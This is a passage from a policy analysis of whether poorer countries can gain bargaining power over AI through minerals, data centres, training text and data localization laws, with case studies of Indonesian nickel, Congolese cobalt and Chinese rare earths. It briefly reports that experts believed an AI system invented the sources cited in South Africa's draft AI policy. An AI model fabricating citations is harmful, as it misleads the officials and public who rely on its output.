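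SAIIA repeats, without giving a source, the usual estimate that Africa has about 1 percent of the world's data centre capacity. This estimate covers all data centres, including those that only store files or run websites, so Africa's share of advanced AI chips is probably smaller. SAIIA also estimates that the United States and China together have 86 percent of data centre capacity, which looks too high. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) puts them at about 70 percent of data centre electricity use, and 86 percent is closer to their share of AI chips.

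Poorer countries are also minor customers of US cloud companies. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) estimates that high-income countries bought 84 percent of US cloud computing exports in 2023. Lower-middle-income countries, a group that includes India, Nigeria and Kenya, bought 2 percent, and low-income countries bought almost none. If Kenya threatened to stop buying American cloud services, it would put very little of the companies' current revenue at risk, though they might worry about future growth.

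### Minerals

Governments have counted minerals for much longer than they have counted AI chips, but they don't record how much of each metal goes into AI. The closest estimate is the IEA's projection of the minerals needed for growth in data centres of all kinds, so AI alone would account for less. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030* gives the IEA's results as shares of total demand in 2024. The mining and refining shares in the table are approximate and refer to 2024 or 2025.

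| Mineral | Main mining country | Main refining country | Use in AI hardware | Data centre growth to 2030, as share of 2024 demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | DR Congo (about three-quarters) | China | Backup batteries, thin layers in chip wiring | No estimate |
| Nickel | Indonesia (over half) | Indonesia | Backup batteries, plating on connectors | No estimate |
| Tantalum | DR Congo (about half) | Probably China | Capacitors, which steady the current to chips | No estimate |
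| Gallium | By-product of aluminium and zinc | China (over 90%) | Power electronics, lasers for optical links | 11% |
| Germanium | By-product of zinc and coal | China | Optical fibre, some high-speed chips | No estimate |
| Rare earths | China (over two-thirds) | China (over 90%) | Magnets in fans and hard drives | 3% |
| Copper | Chile (about a quarter) | China (half of smelting capacity) | Cables, transformers, chip wiring | 2% |
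| Platinum-group metals | South Africa (about 70% of platinum) | South Africa | Hard disk coatings, connectors | No estimate |

Mining a large share of a mineral gives a country little bargaining power over AI if the ore is refined abroad, as most of Congo's cobalt is. For the main energy minerals, the top refining country had an average 70 percent share of refining in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). Latin America mines around 40 percent of the world's copper, but it refines only about a fifth of the key energy minerals it produces, excluding lithium.

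Countries that want to refine their own ore start at a disadvantage. The IEA finds that refineries cost between 20 and more than 150 percent more to build outside the dominant refining country, and about 50 percent more to run. Copper is especially difficult to refine profitably. Smelters normally earn a fee for processing a mine's ore, but China has built so many smelters that the benchmark fee for 2026 is zero. A government that builds a smelter now might have to subsidize it for years. But the IEA estimates that more local refining could raise the value of Latin America's mineral production by nearly half, to about $220 billion in 2035.

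AI developers also need only small amounts of most metals. A graphics processor contains at least 20 minerals, according to Latitude Media, but metal makes up very little of its price. When a metal runs short, its price rises until some buyers drop out. The first to do so tend to be those for whom the metal is a large part of the cost, such as battery makers, since minerals account for about a quarter of the cost of a cell. If Chile stopped exporting copper and world supply fell by a quarter, data centre builders could pay more for cables and transformers and keep building, while less profitable industries went without.

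AI developers need only small quantities of these metals, but if nearly all of the supply stopped, they could not buy enough at any price. China could cause such a stoppage in a few metals. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China provides only a little over 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy, but has some 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. Gallium and germanium are also hard to replace quickly. Refiners recover them while processing other metals, so a higher gallium price does little to increase output unless aluminium or zinc producers install the equipment to extract it.

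Stockpiles give buyers time to adjust. The IEA estimates that holding stocks of 11 high-risk materials would have a net cost of less than $900 million a year for all countries other than the dominant supplier. The amounts stored can be small. The USGS estimates that the world mined 2,500 tonnes of tantalum in 2025, about the weight a hundred shipping containers can carry.

Congo's tantalum output may give its government less bargaining power than the production figures suggest. The country mined 1,300 tonnes, more than three times as much as Rwanda, the next largest producer. In March 2026 the price of tantalum ore reached its highest level in more than two decades after landslides at Rubaya, a major Congolese mine, according to Mining Weekly's *Tantalite prices jump to over two-decade high on Congo supply fears* (2026). But the M23 rebel group seized Rubaya in 2024, and United Nations investigators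 have reported that traders smuggle its ore into Rwanda. Some of the production in Rwanda's statistics may therefore come from Congo, and a government export ban would not stop shipments from a mine the government does not control.

### Text and speech

Most counts of training text begin with Common Crawl, a US non-profit that copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. Its software guesses the main language of each page. In the 2024 crawls, English accounted for somewhat over 40 percent of pages. Russian, German, Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and French had roughly 4 to 6 percent each, Hindi had about 0.2 percent and Swahili about 0.01 percent. German has about a fifth as many speakers as Hindi but more than 20 times as many pages. The software recognizes about 160 languages, so it cannot identify most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

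Developers filter these pages and add other sources, which can make the imbalance worse. About 93 percent of the words in the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, were English. Meta's paper on Llama 2 (2023) lists every language that makes up at least 0.005 percent of the model's training data. The list includes Slovenian and Croatian but not Hindi, Arabic or Swahili. Leading developers now seldom publish such figures, and newer models handle many more languages, so these shares are a poor guide to the latest training data.

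Even the small amounts of text counted for some languages may be overestimates. Kreutzer and colleagues (2022), in *Quality at a Glance*, checked samples from 205 collections of web text, each in a single language. At least 15 contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half of the sentences were acceptable. Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, found that a large part of the web text in less-used languages is machine translated. Developers who collect these pages often get poor translations of English material.

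The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where AI datasets come from, audited nearly 4,000 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024 for *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre et al., 2024). Organizations in North America and Europe had made datasets containing 93 percent of the text. Organizations in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the content in any of the three media. The number of languages and countries represented had grown a great deal, but the distribution had become hardly any more equal since 2013.

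The audit records where a dataset's makers work, so Swahili recordings from Nairobi count as American if a university in California assembled them. It is therefore a good measure of who decides what to collect and under what licence, but a weak one of how much material comes from the Global South. It also leaves out the leading companies' private datasets.

The little text that some languages have online is already in Common Crawl's old crawls, which anyone can download. This weakens the strong position that these figures could suggest their speakers have as suppliers of data that developers lack. For example, a newspaper in Lagos that blocks crawlers today keeps control only of the articles it publishes from now on.

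More publishers are now trying to block AI crawlers. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the Data Provenance Initiative examined 14,000 websites that supply common training datasets. Within a year, site owners had barred AI crawlers from more than a quarter of the material from the most important sources in one of these datasets. The restrictions are only instructions to crawlers, so they work only if developers obey them or courts enforce them.

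Holders of material that never went online can still refuse to share it. A hospital may have decades of scans, a radio station thousands of hours of Hausa or Quechua speech, and a ministry crop records that no satellite can reproduce. Developers can use machine translation or synthetic text instead, but neither supplies the real accents, diagnoses or local facts in these collections. It is hard to know how much developers will pay for the collections, because speakers of many of these languages are not yet profitable customers.

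### Assessment by resource

The table judges each resource by substitutes, replacement time and control, three of the four conditions for leverage.

| Resource | Substitutes for the buyer | Replacement time | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | Good for batteries, fewer for chips | Months to a few years | Congo's government for ore, Chinese refiners for metal |
| Nickel | Good for batteries | A few years | Indonesia's government, along with Chinese owners of refineries |
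| Tantalum | Other types of capacitor, for some uses | Months from stocks, years for new mines | Armed groups and traders as well as governments |
| Gallium, germanium, rare earths | Poor for many uses | Several years | China |
| Copper | Aluminium in some cables | Often more than a decade for a new mine | No single country |
| Platinum-group metals | Some, including recycled metal | Several years | South African companies and government |
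| Data centre sites | Many before construction, few afterwards | One to several years | Host government, though it needs imported chips |
| Advanced chips | Poor | Many years | The United States and Taiwan |
| Public web text | Already copied | None for old text | Nobody for old text, publishers for new text |
| Unpublished records and recordings | Poor when local detail matters | Years to collect again | The hospital, archive or community that holds them |

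South Africa is unusual among mineral producers because it both mines and refines its platinum. But carmakers use far more of the metal than AI companies do, mainly in catalytic converters. Indonesia also refines its own nickel, but C4ADS, a US research group, found in 2025 that Chinese companies controlled about three-quarters of the country's refining capacity. The Indonesian government can tax or license these refineries, but it cannot direct their sales as easily as if it owned them.

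Unpublished data may give more countries a chance to bargain over AI in particular, since holding it does not require a large mine or a refinery. But each collection is useful for only a few purposes. If a chatbot developer cannot agree with a Kenyan hospital on access to its data, it can release the chatbot anyway and lose only some accuracy on Kenyan medical questions. The hospital therefore has more leverage over a company building a medical product for East Africa than over one training a general-purpose model.

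Governments may also be overlooking some of their options. Liu and Turobov reviewed 117 policy documents and found that about a third of all references to the supply chain concerned four subjects: public investment, standards bodies, rules on hosting data, and national datasets. The documents did not mention a third of the 137 supply chain elements. Brazil and India, for example, both refine bauxite on a large scale, and their plants could add equipment to recover gallium from the same process. This would be difficult, partly because only one or two specialized companies outside China supply equipment for refining gallium to the highest purity, according to the IEA. A new producer would also need buyers willing to keep paying its higher price if cheap Chinese gallium returned to the market.

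## What happened when countries restricted mineral exports

Governments now restrict mineral exports often enough to provide some evidence of how buyers respond. Emerging Europe's *Rough trade* reports that export restrictions on critical raw materials increased fivefold between 2009 and 2024, according to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. In 2022–2024, restrictions affected 67 percent of the cobalt trade and 45 percent of the rare earth trade.

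The effect of a restriction is hard to measure because nobody can observe what prices and output would have been without it. Governments tend to restrict exports when prices are low, and low prices often recover on their own. Other events also affect prices. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a major cause of nickel's record price in 2022, two years after Indonesia restored its export ban. The best evidence therefore comes from comparing a restricted mineral, or the districts that mine it, with similar minerals or districts over the same years.

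| Exporter and mineral | Restriction | Price | Buyers' response | Exporter's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, nickel ore | Ban in January 2014, relaxed in 2017, restored in January 2020 | Rose in early 2014 | Chinese companies built smelters in Indonesia | A large processing industry, mostly under Chinese control |
| DR Congo, cobalt | Suspension in February 2025, quotas from October 2025, new suspension in November 2026 | More than quadrupled, then almost halved | Used up stocks, turned to recycled metal | Higher prices on less than half the volume |
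| China, gallium and germanium | Licences from August 2023, ban on sales to the United States from December 2024, suspended in November 2025 | Rose severalfold outside China | Plans for refineries elsewhere | A bargaining chip in the 2025 truce |
| China, rare earths | Tight quotas in 2010, licences from April 2025, wider rules in October 2025, soon suspended | Up to 4,500 percent for some in 2010 | Substitutes and new plants, and US concessions in 2025 | Relief from some US export controls |

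### Indonesia's nickel and bauxite

In 2014 Indonesia, then the world's largest exporter of both nickel ore and bauxite, banned exports of both to get companies to process them domestically. A 2009 law had announced the ban, but few investors built smelters in the meantime because they doubted that the government would give up so much revenue. In the ban's first year, nickel ore output fell by 76 percent and bauxite output by 96 percent.

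*The (Un)intended Consequences of Export Restrictions* (Bosker, Van Den Herik and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same Indonesian export restriction had opposite results for nickel and bauxite. China had been buying more than 80 percent of Indonesia's nickel ore, which was cheaper and easier to process than ore from other countries. To keep access to it, Chinese companies invested billions of dollars in Indonesian smelters. Bauxite was easier to find elsewhere, so Chinese buyers switched to Guinea, which sold ore of similar quality at a similar price. They had little reason to build anything in Indonesia.

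Bosker and colleagues estimated the ban's effect on jobs by comparing the change in employment after the ban in districts that mine nickel or bauxite with the change in districts that mine neither. In a preliminary draft, having an additional 4 percent of a district's land under nickel licences was associated with 3.7 percent more employment. For bauxite, an additional 5 percent of land was associated with about 5 percent less employment. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *New research reveals when export bans backfire* gives a later estimate that each affected bauxite district lost around 1.5 percent of its jobs.

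The contrast between the minerals is more reliable than the exact numbers, because only 15 districts had nickel licences and only nine had bauxite licences. The method measures local gains, not national ones. If workers left other districts for jobs at the smelters, some of the apparent gain was matched by losses in those districts.

Estimates of how much Indonesia's nickel exports grew depend heavily on the starting year. *How Indonesia's ban on raw nickel exports provides lessons* (Utamawati and Yusuf, 2026) puts them at about $15 billion in 2023, compared with at most about $1 billion a year before the 2020 ban. But its series begins in 2015, when the first ban had already stopped most ore sales. *Downstream Industries* (Phenomenal World, 2023) uses a broader definition and starts from 2013, before either ban. It shows exports rising from $6 billion to nearly $30 billion in 2022, a year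 of exceptionally high prices. That roughly fivefold increase is still large, and the number of nickel smelters grew from two in 2014 to 59 in 2025.

### Who gained from the smelters

Indonesia gained a nickel refining industry but became more dependent on one buyer, China. Chinese companies control most of the refining capacity, and more than 90 percent of Indonesia's exports of ferronickel and nickel alloy went to China in 2024. Mining companies in Indonesia can no longer sell their ore abroad, so a few groups of smelters can dictate its price. The government also exempted nickel companies from corporate tax for five to 20 years, which reduced its own share of the profits.

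A simulation of the lithium market shows why miners can lose from an export ban even when the price of the metal rises. *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access* (2026) models what would have happened in 2024 if the rest of the world had stopped selling lithium ore to China. Refineries elsewhere could not have handled all the extra ore, so ore would have become cheaper outside China. World output of refined lithium would have fallen by 25 percent and its price risen by 77 percent. Owners of refineries outside China would have gained at the expense of the mines that supplied them. The simulation holds refining capacity fixed, so it describes the period before new plants open.

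Indonesia also hoped that cheap nickel would help its manufacturers. *Nickel, Steel and Cars* (Kee and Xie, 2025) studied industries that use iron and steel, such as car parts and machinery. It found that the domestic share of the value of these industries' exports rose by 5.6 percent between 2011 and 2020 relative to other industries. But the average firm became smaller, which suggests that cheaper materials allowed less productive firms to enter. The study's data end in 2020, so they provide little evidence about the full ban. In 2025 manufacturers still relied heavily on imported steel because local plants produced little of the quality they needed.

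The battery industry that the Indonesian government wanted has developed slowly. A consortium led by South Korea's LG withdrew from a planned $7.7 billion battery project after five years of negotiations, and China's Huayou took its place. In case studies of Indonesia, Congo, Argentina and Zimbabwe, the OECD working paper *Trade and domestic effects of export restrictions* found that the gains generally stayed in the first stages of processing or went largely to foreign investors.

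The smelters have also damaged the environment. Many run on coal power, which pollutes the air in nickel districts. *Causal Attribution of Coastal Water Clarity Degradation to Nickel Processing Expansion* (2026) attributes a decline in coastal water clarity to Morowali, the largest nickel industrial park.

The European Union challenged Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports at the WTO in 2019, and a panel ruled that the ban broke the general rule against export prohibitions. Indonesia appealed. The WTO's appeals body cannot hear cases because the United States has blocked the appointment of its judges, so the ruling has had no legal force.

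Trade deals have put more pressure on Indonesia than the ruling has. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD 2026) notes that Indonesia accepted limits on export restrictions in a deal with the European Union in September 2025. In February 2026, it promised the United States that it would remove its restrictions on critical mineral exports to the US. The US government had earlier threatened Indonesian goods with a 32 percent tariff, then lowered it to 19 percent as part of the negotiations. The United States thus used access to its own market to regain access to the ore that Indonesia had used to attract factories.

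### Congo's cobalt

The Democratic Republic of Congo suspended cobalt exports in February 2025, when the price was at a nine-year low. It extended the suspension in June and replaced it in October with quotas of 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027 (S&P Global, 2025). Mining companies get 87,000 tonnes of each year's quota, and the government reserves the rest for projects it considers strategically important. The first truck carrying cobalt under the quotas reportedly left the country only in January 2026 (Cobalt Institute, *Cobalt Market Report Q4 2025*, 2026).

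The restrictions very probably raised the price of cobalt at first, since Congo had been by far the largest supplier. It exported 61,441 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, down from more than 145,000 in the same months of 2024. MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026) reports that the price of cobalt hydroxide, Congo's main export, more than quadrupled. The price then fell by almost half from its April peak, even though the quotas were still in force.

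To earn as much from this smaller volume as it did in 2024, Congo would need about 2.4 times the 2024 price. The price was probably well above that level in April and probably below it by November. This comparison leaves out the cobalt that companies have stored and can sell later. But buyers know about this stock, which makes them less willing to pay a high price now.

Congo could wait partly because its large mines produce copper along with cobalt. They can sell the copper and store the cobalt, so a cobalt ban does not force them to close. Ncube (2026) reports in *Congo's Cobalt Quotas Push Miners Toward Copper* that the quotas have led companies to focus more on copper. Small-scale miners who depend on cobalt do not have copper income to fall back on.

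On 30 November 2026 the government suspended exports again. Its regulator blamed lower consumption, growing inventories and speculation for the fall in prices, and said it would review the ban after four months. Indonesia, the second-largest producer, could gain customers in the meantime. The Cobalt Institute had already warned that the quotas might destroy some demand in 2027, as battery makers turn to designs without cobalt.

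Estimates of the long-term benefit are therefore uncertain. S&P Global projected that Congo's export value would be about 24 percent higher in 2027 than in 2024, according to Semafor's *DR Congo's cobalt quotas force miners to stockpile, pivot, or pause*, but that projection predates the new suspension. The head of Congo's state cobalt company told S&P Global that he considers the policy a success (*Congo's cobalt export restrictions boost prices, spur sustainable growth*, 2026).

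Congo's government has gained more control over who exports. In June 2026 it took back companies' unused quotas and gave them to a state-controlled entity (Reuters, *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas*, 2026). It also wants to use its strategic quota to reward companies that process cobalt in Congo. Processing could be a better source of local jobs than a high cobalt price, but the refineries would have to compete with much cheaper ones in China.

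### China's controls on refined metals

China can withhold refined metal as well as ore, so a buyer cannot get around its restrictions by finding another mine. Its restrictions first proved disruptive in 2010, when it limited rare earth exports after a diplomatic dispute with Japan. Some prices rose by as much as 4,500 percent, according to NDTV.

Foreign companies responded to China's rare earth restrictions by finding ways to use less of the metals. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) compared industries that relied heavily on rare earths with those that did not. Outside China, the more reliant industries developed more technology related to rare earths, and their exports grew relative to those of other industries. In the paper's economic model, fitted to these data, the new technology made up for the losses the restrictions had caused.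 The restrictions therefore ended up helping some of the foreign manufacturers they had first harmed. Even so, China still dominated rare earth refining 15 years later, as foreign companies had built little refining capacity of their own.

China began using mineral controls against US chip policy in 2023, when it required licences for exports of gallium and germanium. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, one day after the US government tightened its controls on chips. Prices outside China rose severalfold. In October 2025 the United States and Australia agreed to help fund a gallium refinery in Western Australia.

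In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China required export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks some carmakers ran short of magnets, and Ford briefly stopped production at a plant in Chicago. The two governments reached a first settlement in June. In July the United States lifted recent restrictions on selling chip-design software to China and said it would again let Nvidia sell the H20 there, an AI chip designed to comply with earlier US controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly linked the H20 decision to the agreement on magnets.

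In October China announced much wider rules. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export many products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and officials would examine sales for advanced chips case by case. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. When he met President Xi Jinping at the end of the month, China agreed to suspend the October rules for a year, and the United States agreed to suspend a rule that extended its export blacklist to companies' subsidiaries. The United States also lowered some tariffs. China then suspended its ban on selling gallium and germanium to American buyers but kept the licensing system it had introduced in April.

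This is the clearest case of a state using minerals to get access to AI technology, but minerals were not the only reason for the US concession. Nvidia had lobbied hard to sell its chips in China, and some US officials thought selling older chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Chinese regulators later discouraged companies from buying the H20, which suggests the concession was less valuable than it seemed.

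Americans who oppose such deals worry about the next dispute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that concessions on US export controls would give China more reason to escalate again. China may also lose leverage if it restricts mineral exports often. *How China's Rare Earth Export Restrictions Triggered Diversification*, by Thakare and Verma, describes China's 2025 controls as an industrial shock that pushed buyers to look for other suppliers.

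Indonesia and Congo could not easily copy China's strategy. China could interrupt production in American factories within weeks, had a large domestic market for the metals it did not export, and was bargaining with the US government, which controls AI chip exports. If Congo stops exporting cobalt, Chinese refineries run short first, and the US government has little reason to offer AI chips to restart exports.

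### What minerals have bought in AI

Indonesia and Congo do not appear to have gained chips, access to models or a say in AI rules by restricting exports. Their governments had other aims, mainly factories and higher prices, so their record does not prove that such a trade is impossible. The closest example outside China may be Kazakhstan, which signed a memorandum on critical minerals with the United States in November 2025 and, on the same visit to Washington, announced a plan to buy about $2 billion of Nvidia chips. But Kazakhstan was paying for the chips, and the minerals may only have improved the political mood.

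Congo and the United States signed a partnership in December 2025, on the same occasion as a peace accord between Congo and Rwanda. The partnership promotes investment in mines and infrastructure and gives American investors the first opportunity to bid on designated mineral projects, according to AP's *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for rechargeable batteries* (2026). It gives the United States a way to compete with China, Congo's main partner in minerals.

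Congo's government wanted American help against the M23 rebels as well as investment. Days after the signing, M23 captured Uvira, a large city in eastern Congo. Giving American companies the right to make the first offer also takes away some of Congo's bargaining power, because other bidders may not spend time on a project that an American company can take first. If American companies invest, however, Congo will depend less on Chinese buyers and could get better terms from both.

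Pax Silica, a US-led group that the State Department launched in December 2025, aims to secure the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and models. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom were the first to sign its declaration with the United States. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India signed in early 2026. The declaration is a nonbinding political statement and does not guarantee any member a particular number of chips. Its signatories intend to invest together, rely less on single suppliers, and protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern," which in practice means mainly China.

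Congo, Indonesia, Chile and South Africa were not among the founders, even though minerals are part of the group's purpose. Australia is a major mining country, but the other founders mostly contribute chipmaking, technology or capital. The United States left India out of the first meeting but admitted it two months later. India has a huge market and many chip engineers but exports few of the minerals that AI hardware needs. So far, membership has depended more on technology, money and customers than on minerals.

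Bot Populi cites Pax Silica and the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as signs that the world is splitting into blocs. Two competing blocs could help mineral producers by giving them a choice of partners, but could also make it risky to sell to both.

### South Africa's platinum and its draft AI policy

South Africa has not restricted its platinum exports, but some people think it should demand something in return for them. The lawyer Nathan-Ross Adams points out in *South Africa Has AI Leverage. Its Draft Policy Leaves It Unused* (2026) that the country has about 88 percent of the world's reserves of platinum-group metals, which chipmakers and data centres need. It also has Africa's largest data centre market and plenty of sun for solar power. American and Chinese companies are competing to serve the country. Microsoft plans to spend 5.4 billion rand (about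 $300 million) there by the end of 2027, and Huawei offers the Chinese model DeepSeek on its own cloud, reportedly at a discount of more than 90 percent in some cases.

The government published a draft AI policy in April 2026. Adams objected that it set no minimum terms for large cloud investments. It did not require companies to transfer technology or report how much computing power they had installed, and it listed several major choices only as options. He wanted mandatory terms for foreign computing investments above 500 million rand, a threshold for reporting computing power, and a national AI safety institute. His plan would use leverage to win rules as well as money, including requirements that cloud companies keep records of how customers use their infrastructure and cut off those who break safety rules.

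The platinum part of this argument is weak. An export ban would mainly hurt carmakers, which have no say over AI, while data centre builders could pay more. Cloud companies buy finished equipment and may not notice which country the platinum came from. South Africa would also suffer quickly, since its platinum mines employ more than 150,000 people. Unmined reserves matter little in a dispute that lasts months, because buyers can use stockpiles, recycled metal and supplies from Russia and Zimbabwe.

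When the US government imposed a 30 percent tariff on South African goods in August 2025, it exempted platinum-group metals, which is some evidence that American buyers value the supply. But it made similar exceptions for many minerals from other countries, and a tariff exemption is a much smaller concession than a supply of chips.

Adams's case for setting terms on data centres does not depend on South Africa's platinum. Microsoft and Huawei want permits, electricity and government contracts there, so the government can attach conditions to these without closing a mine. The companies might respond by investing less, but South Africa would be bargaining with the firms whose behaviour it wants to change.

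Three days after Adams published his article, Communications Minister Solly Malatsi withdrew the draft because its reference list contained invented sources, as SAnews reported in *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). News24 had discovered them, and experts believed an AI system had made them up. The formal notice of 12 June withdrew the whole draft, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

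A new version of South Africa's AI policy is due before the cabinet by March 2027, and the public can comment only after that, according to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026). In November, officials told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the new version. Committee members are considering a separate AI law, reports *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026). Microsoft may have spent most of its 5.4 billion rand before either a policy or a law takes effect.

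## Data localization laws and the trade agreements that limit them

Data is harder to stop at the border than a truck of ore, because a government cannot easily separate hospital records, for example, from other internet traffic. To keep data in the country, it has to regulate the companies that hold it. By early 2023, the OECD had counted 100 data localization measures in 40 countries. More than two-thirds of these measures required companies to store data locally and also banned them from sending it abroad.

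Governments wrote most of these laws to help bank supervisors, police or privacy regulators, and few of the laws mention AI. How much they affect an AI developer depends on what they forbid companies to do with the data.

### Four legal designs

The mildest localization laws require a company to keep a copy of the data in the country but let it send another copy abroad. Kenya's 2021 regulations take this approach for some data of strategic interest to the state. Organizations that run elections, public finance systems, schools or health services must either process personal data in Kenya or keep "at least one serving copy" there.

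Stricter rules forbid companies from storing the data abroad. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, ordered payment companies to keep all their payment data "in a system only in India." They may process payments abroad, but under 2019 guidance they must delete the foreign copy within a day. The rule still applies. In 2021 the RBI barred American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers for not complying, and it lifted the last of these bans in August 2022. The companies probably complied because they wanted to keep growing in India, and a smaller country could not count on having the same leverage.

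Other laws require the processing itself to happen in the country. Under the Central Bank of Nigeria's 2011 rules on card payments, domestic transactions between Nigerian banks "shall not under any circumstance be routed outside Nigeria". Indonesia's Government Regulation 71 of 2019 requires public bodies to manage, process and store their data in Indonesia unless the necessary technology is unavailable there. An earlier regulation also required many private companies to use local data centres. Regulation 71 lets these companies use servers abroad if Indonesian authorities can still supervise them and access the data, although financial companies must follow separate rules.

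General privacy laws usually let companies send personal data abroad under certain conditions. In Brazil, a company may send personal data to a country whose protection Brazilian authorities consider adequate, or it can sign standard contract clauses with the recipient. The data protection authority issued these clauses in August 2024 and gave companies a year to adopt them. In January 2026, Brazil and the European Union recognized each other's protection as adequate. Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 and Indonesia's privacy law of 2022 set similar conditions. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 does too, and it also requires a person's consent before sensitive data, such as health records, can leave the country.

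India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 allows transfers by default, except to countries the government restricts. The Act's rules, published in November 2025, would also let the government list kinds of personal data that the most important companies must ensure are "not transferred outside the territory of India." Companies have until May 2027 to comply with most of the Act, so the RBI's older order remains the stronger restriction for now.

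Vietnam combines several approaches to localization. A 2022 decree required domestic companies to store users' data in Vietnam. Foreign companies in ten sectors, including social media and e-commerce, had to do so only if they failed to cooperate over a violation and the Ministry of Public Security then ordered it. In July 2026 a new cybersecurity law replaced the one the decree was based on, so the details now depend on new decrees. Under a separate personal data law, in force since January 2026, companies must file an assessment when they send personal data abroad. Companies that violate the transfer rules can be fined up to 5 percent of their previous year's revenue.

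### What the designs do to an AI developer

Suppose a bank is willing to share its customer records with an American developer, who wants to use them to train a model that predicts which loans will fail.

| Design | Where the developer can train | What the government gains |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a local copy | Anywhere | A copy that its regulators can inspect |
| Store only locally | In the country, or abroad if the law allows temporary processing | Control over the only lasting copy |
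| Process only locally | In the country | Demand for local data centres and chips |
| Transfer on conditions | Anywhere that meets the conditions | A contract or an assessment that it can enforce |

Requiring a local copy adds to the bank's storage but doesn't change the developer's plans. Requiring that data be stored only locally is more of an obstacle, but a law about stored records may not cover what a model has learned from them, which remains in the model if the developer trains abroad and then deletes the records. The RBI's one-day exception is meant for processing payments, so a bank would be stretching it by using it for training, but a law with a looser exception would have this gap.

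Of the four rules, only local processing forces the developer to find chips in the country. In the 2023 census of cloud computing by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, South Africa was the only African country where the largest cloud companies rented out AI chips. A Nigerian bank under such a rule would have had to buy its own chips or use a smaller model. The developer might also use federated learning, which sends the model to the data and returns only the changes to the model's parameters. In any of these cases, the developer could export the finished model unless the law also restricted that.

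The same laws can apply to what users type into a chatbot. If a country required providers to process these conversations locally, they would have to run their models there or leave. Storing data locally is much easier. In 2025 OpenAI began letting business customers in India and several other Asian countries store their data in their own country, which did not require OpenAI to train any models there.

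Localization laws cannot recall public text that developers have already copied. India's privacy law does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. Localization also does not require anyone to pay for data, and some governments have sought payment through separate agreements over health data. Nor does it affect how a model behaves, since a developer could train a chatbot entirely in Jakarta and still have it follow guidelines written in San Francisco.

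Rules on what data may be used for can affect AI training more directly than rules on where it is kept. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' public posts to train AI and threatened a daily fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000). It did not ask where Meta kept the posts. The authority lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users and make it easier for them to object. It did not obtain any payment or any say over the model.

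### Estimates of the economic cost

Most economists who have studied restrictions on data find them costly, but few have separated localization from other rules. In *The Costs of Data Localisation* (2014), Matthias Bauer and colleagues at ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, estimated how regulation affects productivity in data-intensive industries and put the result into a model of world trade. They calculated that the laws passed or proposed would reduce GDP by 0.1 percent in India, 0.5 percent in Indonesia and 1.7 percent in Vietnam, and investment by 1.4, 2.3 and 3.1 percent respectively. These laws included privacy duties as well as localization, so the estimates show the cost of both. Some of the laws never took effect in the form the study assumed, and Brazil dropped its localization proposal in 2014.

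In *Do Data Policy Restrictions Inhibit Trade in Services?* (2021), Martina Ferracane and Erik van der Marel scored the data policies of 64 countries from 2006 to 2016 and used actual trade records to compare services that rely heavily on software with services that do not. Countries with stricter limits on sending data abroad imported less of the software-intensive services. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated that lifting the limits would raise services imports by about 5 percent on average. Comparing services within the same country rules out many other explanations, but a government that restricts data may also protect the same industries in other ways. Some of these governments want lower imports, so the result does not by itself show that the policy failed.

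The most quoted estimate of the effect on prices comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies. Nigel Cory and Luke Dascoli (2021) found that a one-point increase in a country's score for data restrictions reduced its trade by 7 percent and its productivity by 2.9 percent over five years, and raised prices in industries that use data by 1.5 percent. They built the score from the OECD's data on market regulation in general, so a country may score badly because it regulates many things heavily. The estimates are therefore a poor guide to the effect of a single localization law.

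Studies of individual companies come mainly from richer countries. Ferracane, Janez Kren and van der Marel (2020) found that, in a sample of developed economies, firms that depend on data were less productive under strict data policies. Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024) used unusually detailed records from a cloud company to compare European companies with similar American ones before and after the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Two years later, the European companies were storing 26 percent less data and doing 15 percent less computing relative to the American ones, which was consistent with a 20 percent increase in the cost of data. But the regulation covers far more than data transfers, and a Kenyan hospital that has never used a cloud service might respond differently.

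There is less evidence on whether localization attracts investment. Mastercard announced in 2019 that it would spend about $350 million on a processing centre in India, a year after the RBI's order. But Indonesia relaxed its rules for private companies in 2019, and Google and Amazon opened cloud regions near Jakarta within three years. Indonesian banks and public bodies still needed local servers, so localization may have contributed. A large market can also attract data centres because customers nearby get faster service. In a small country, a cloud company might stop offering a service that it would have to host locally.

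### The value of legal control

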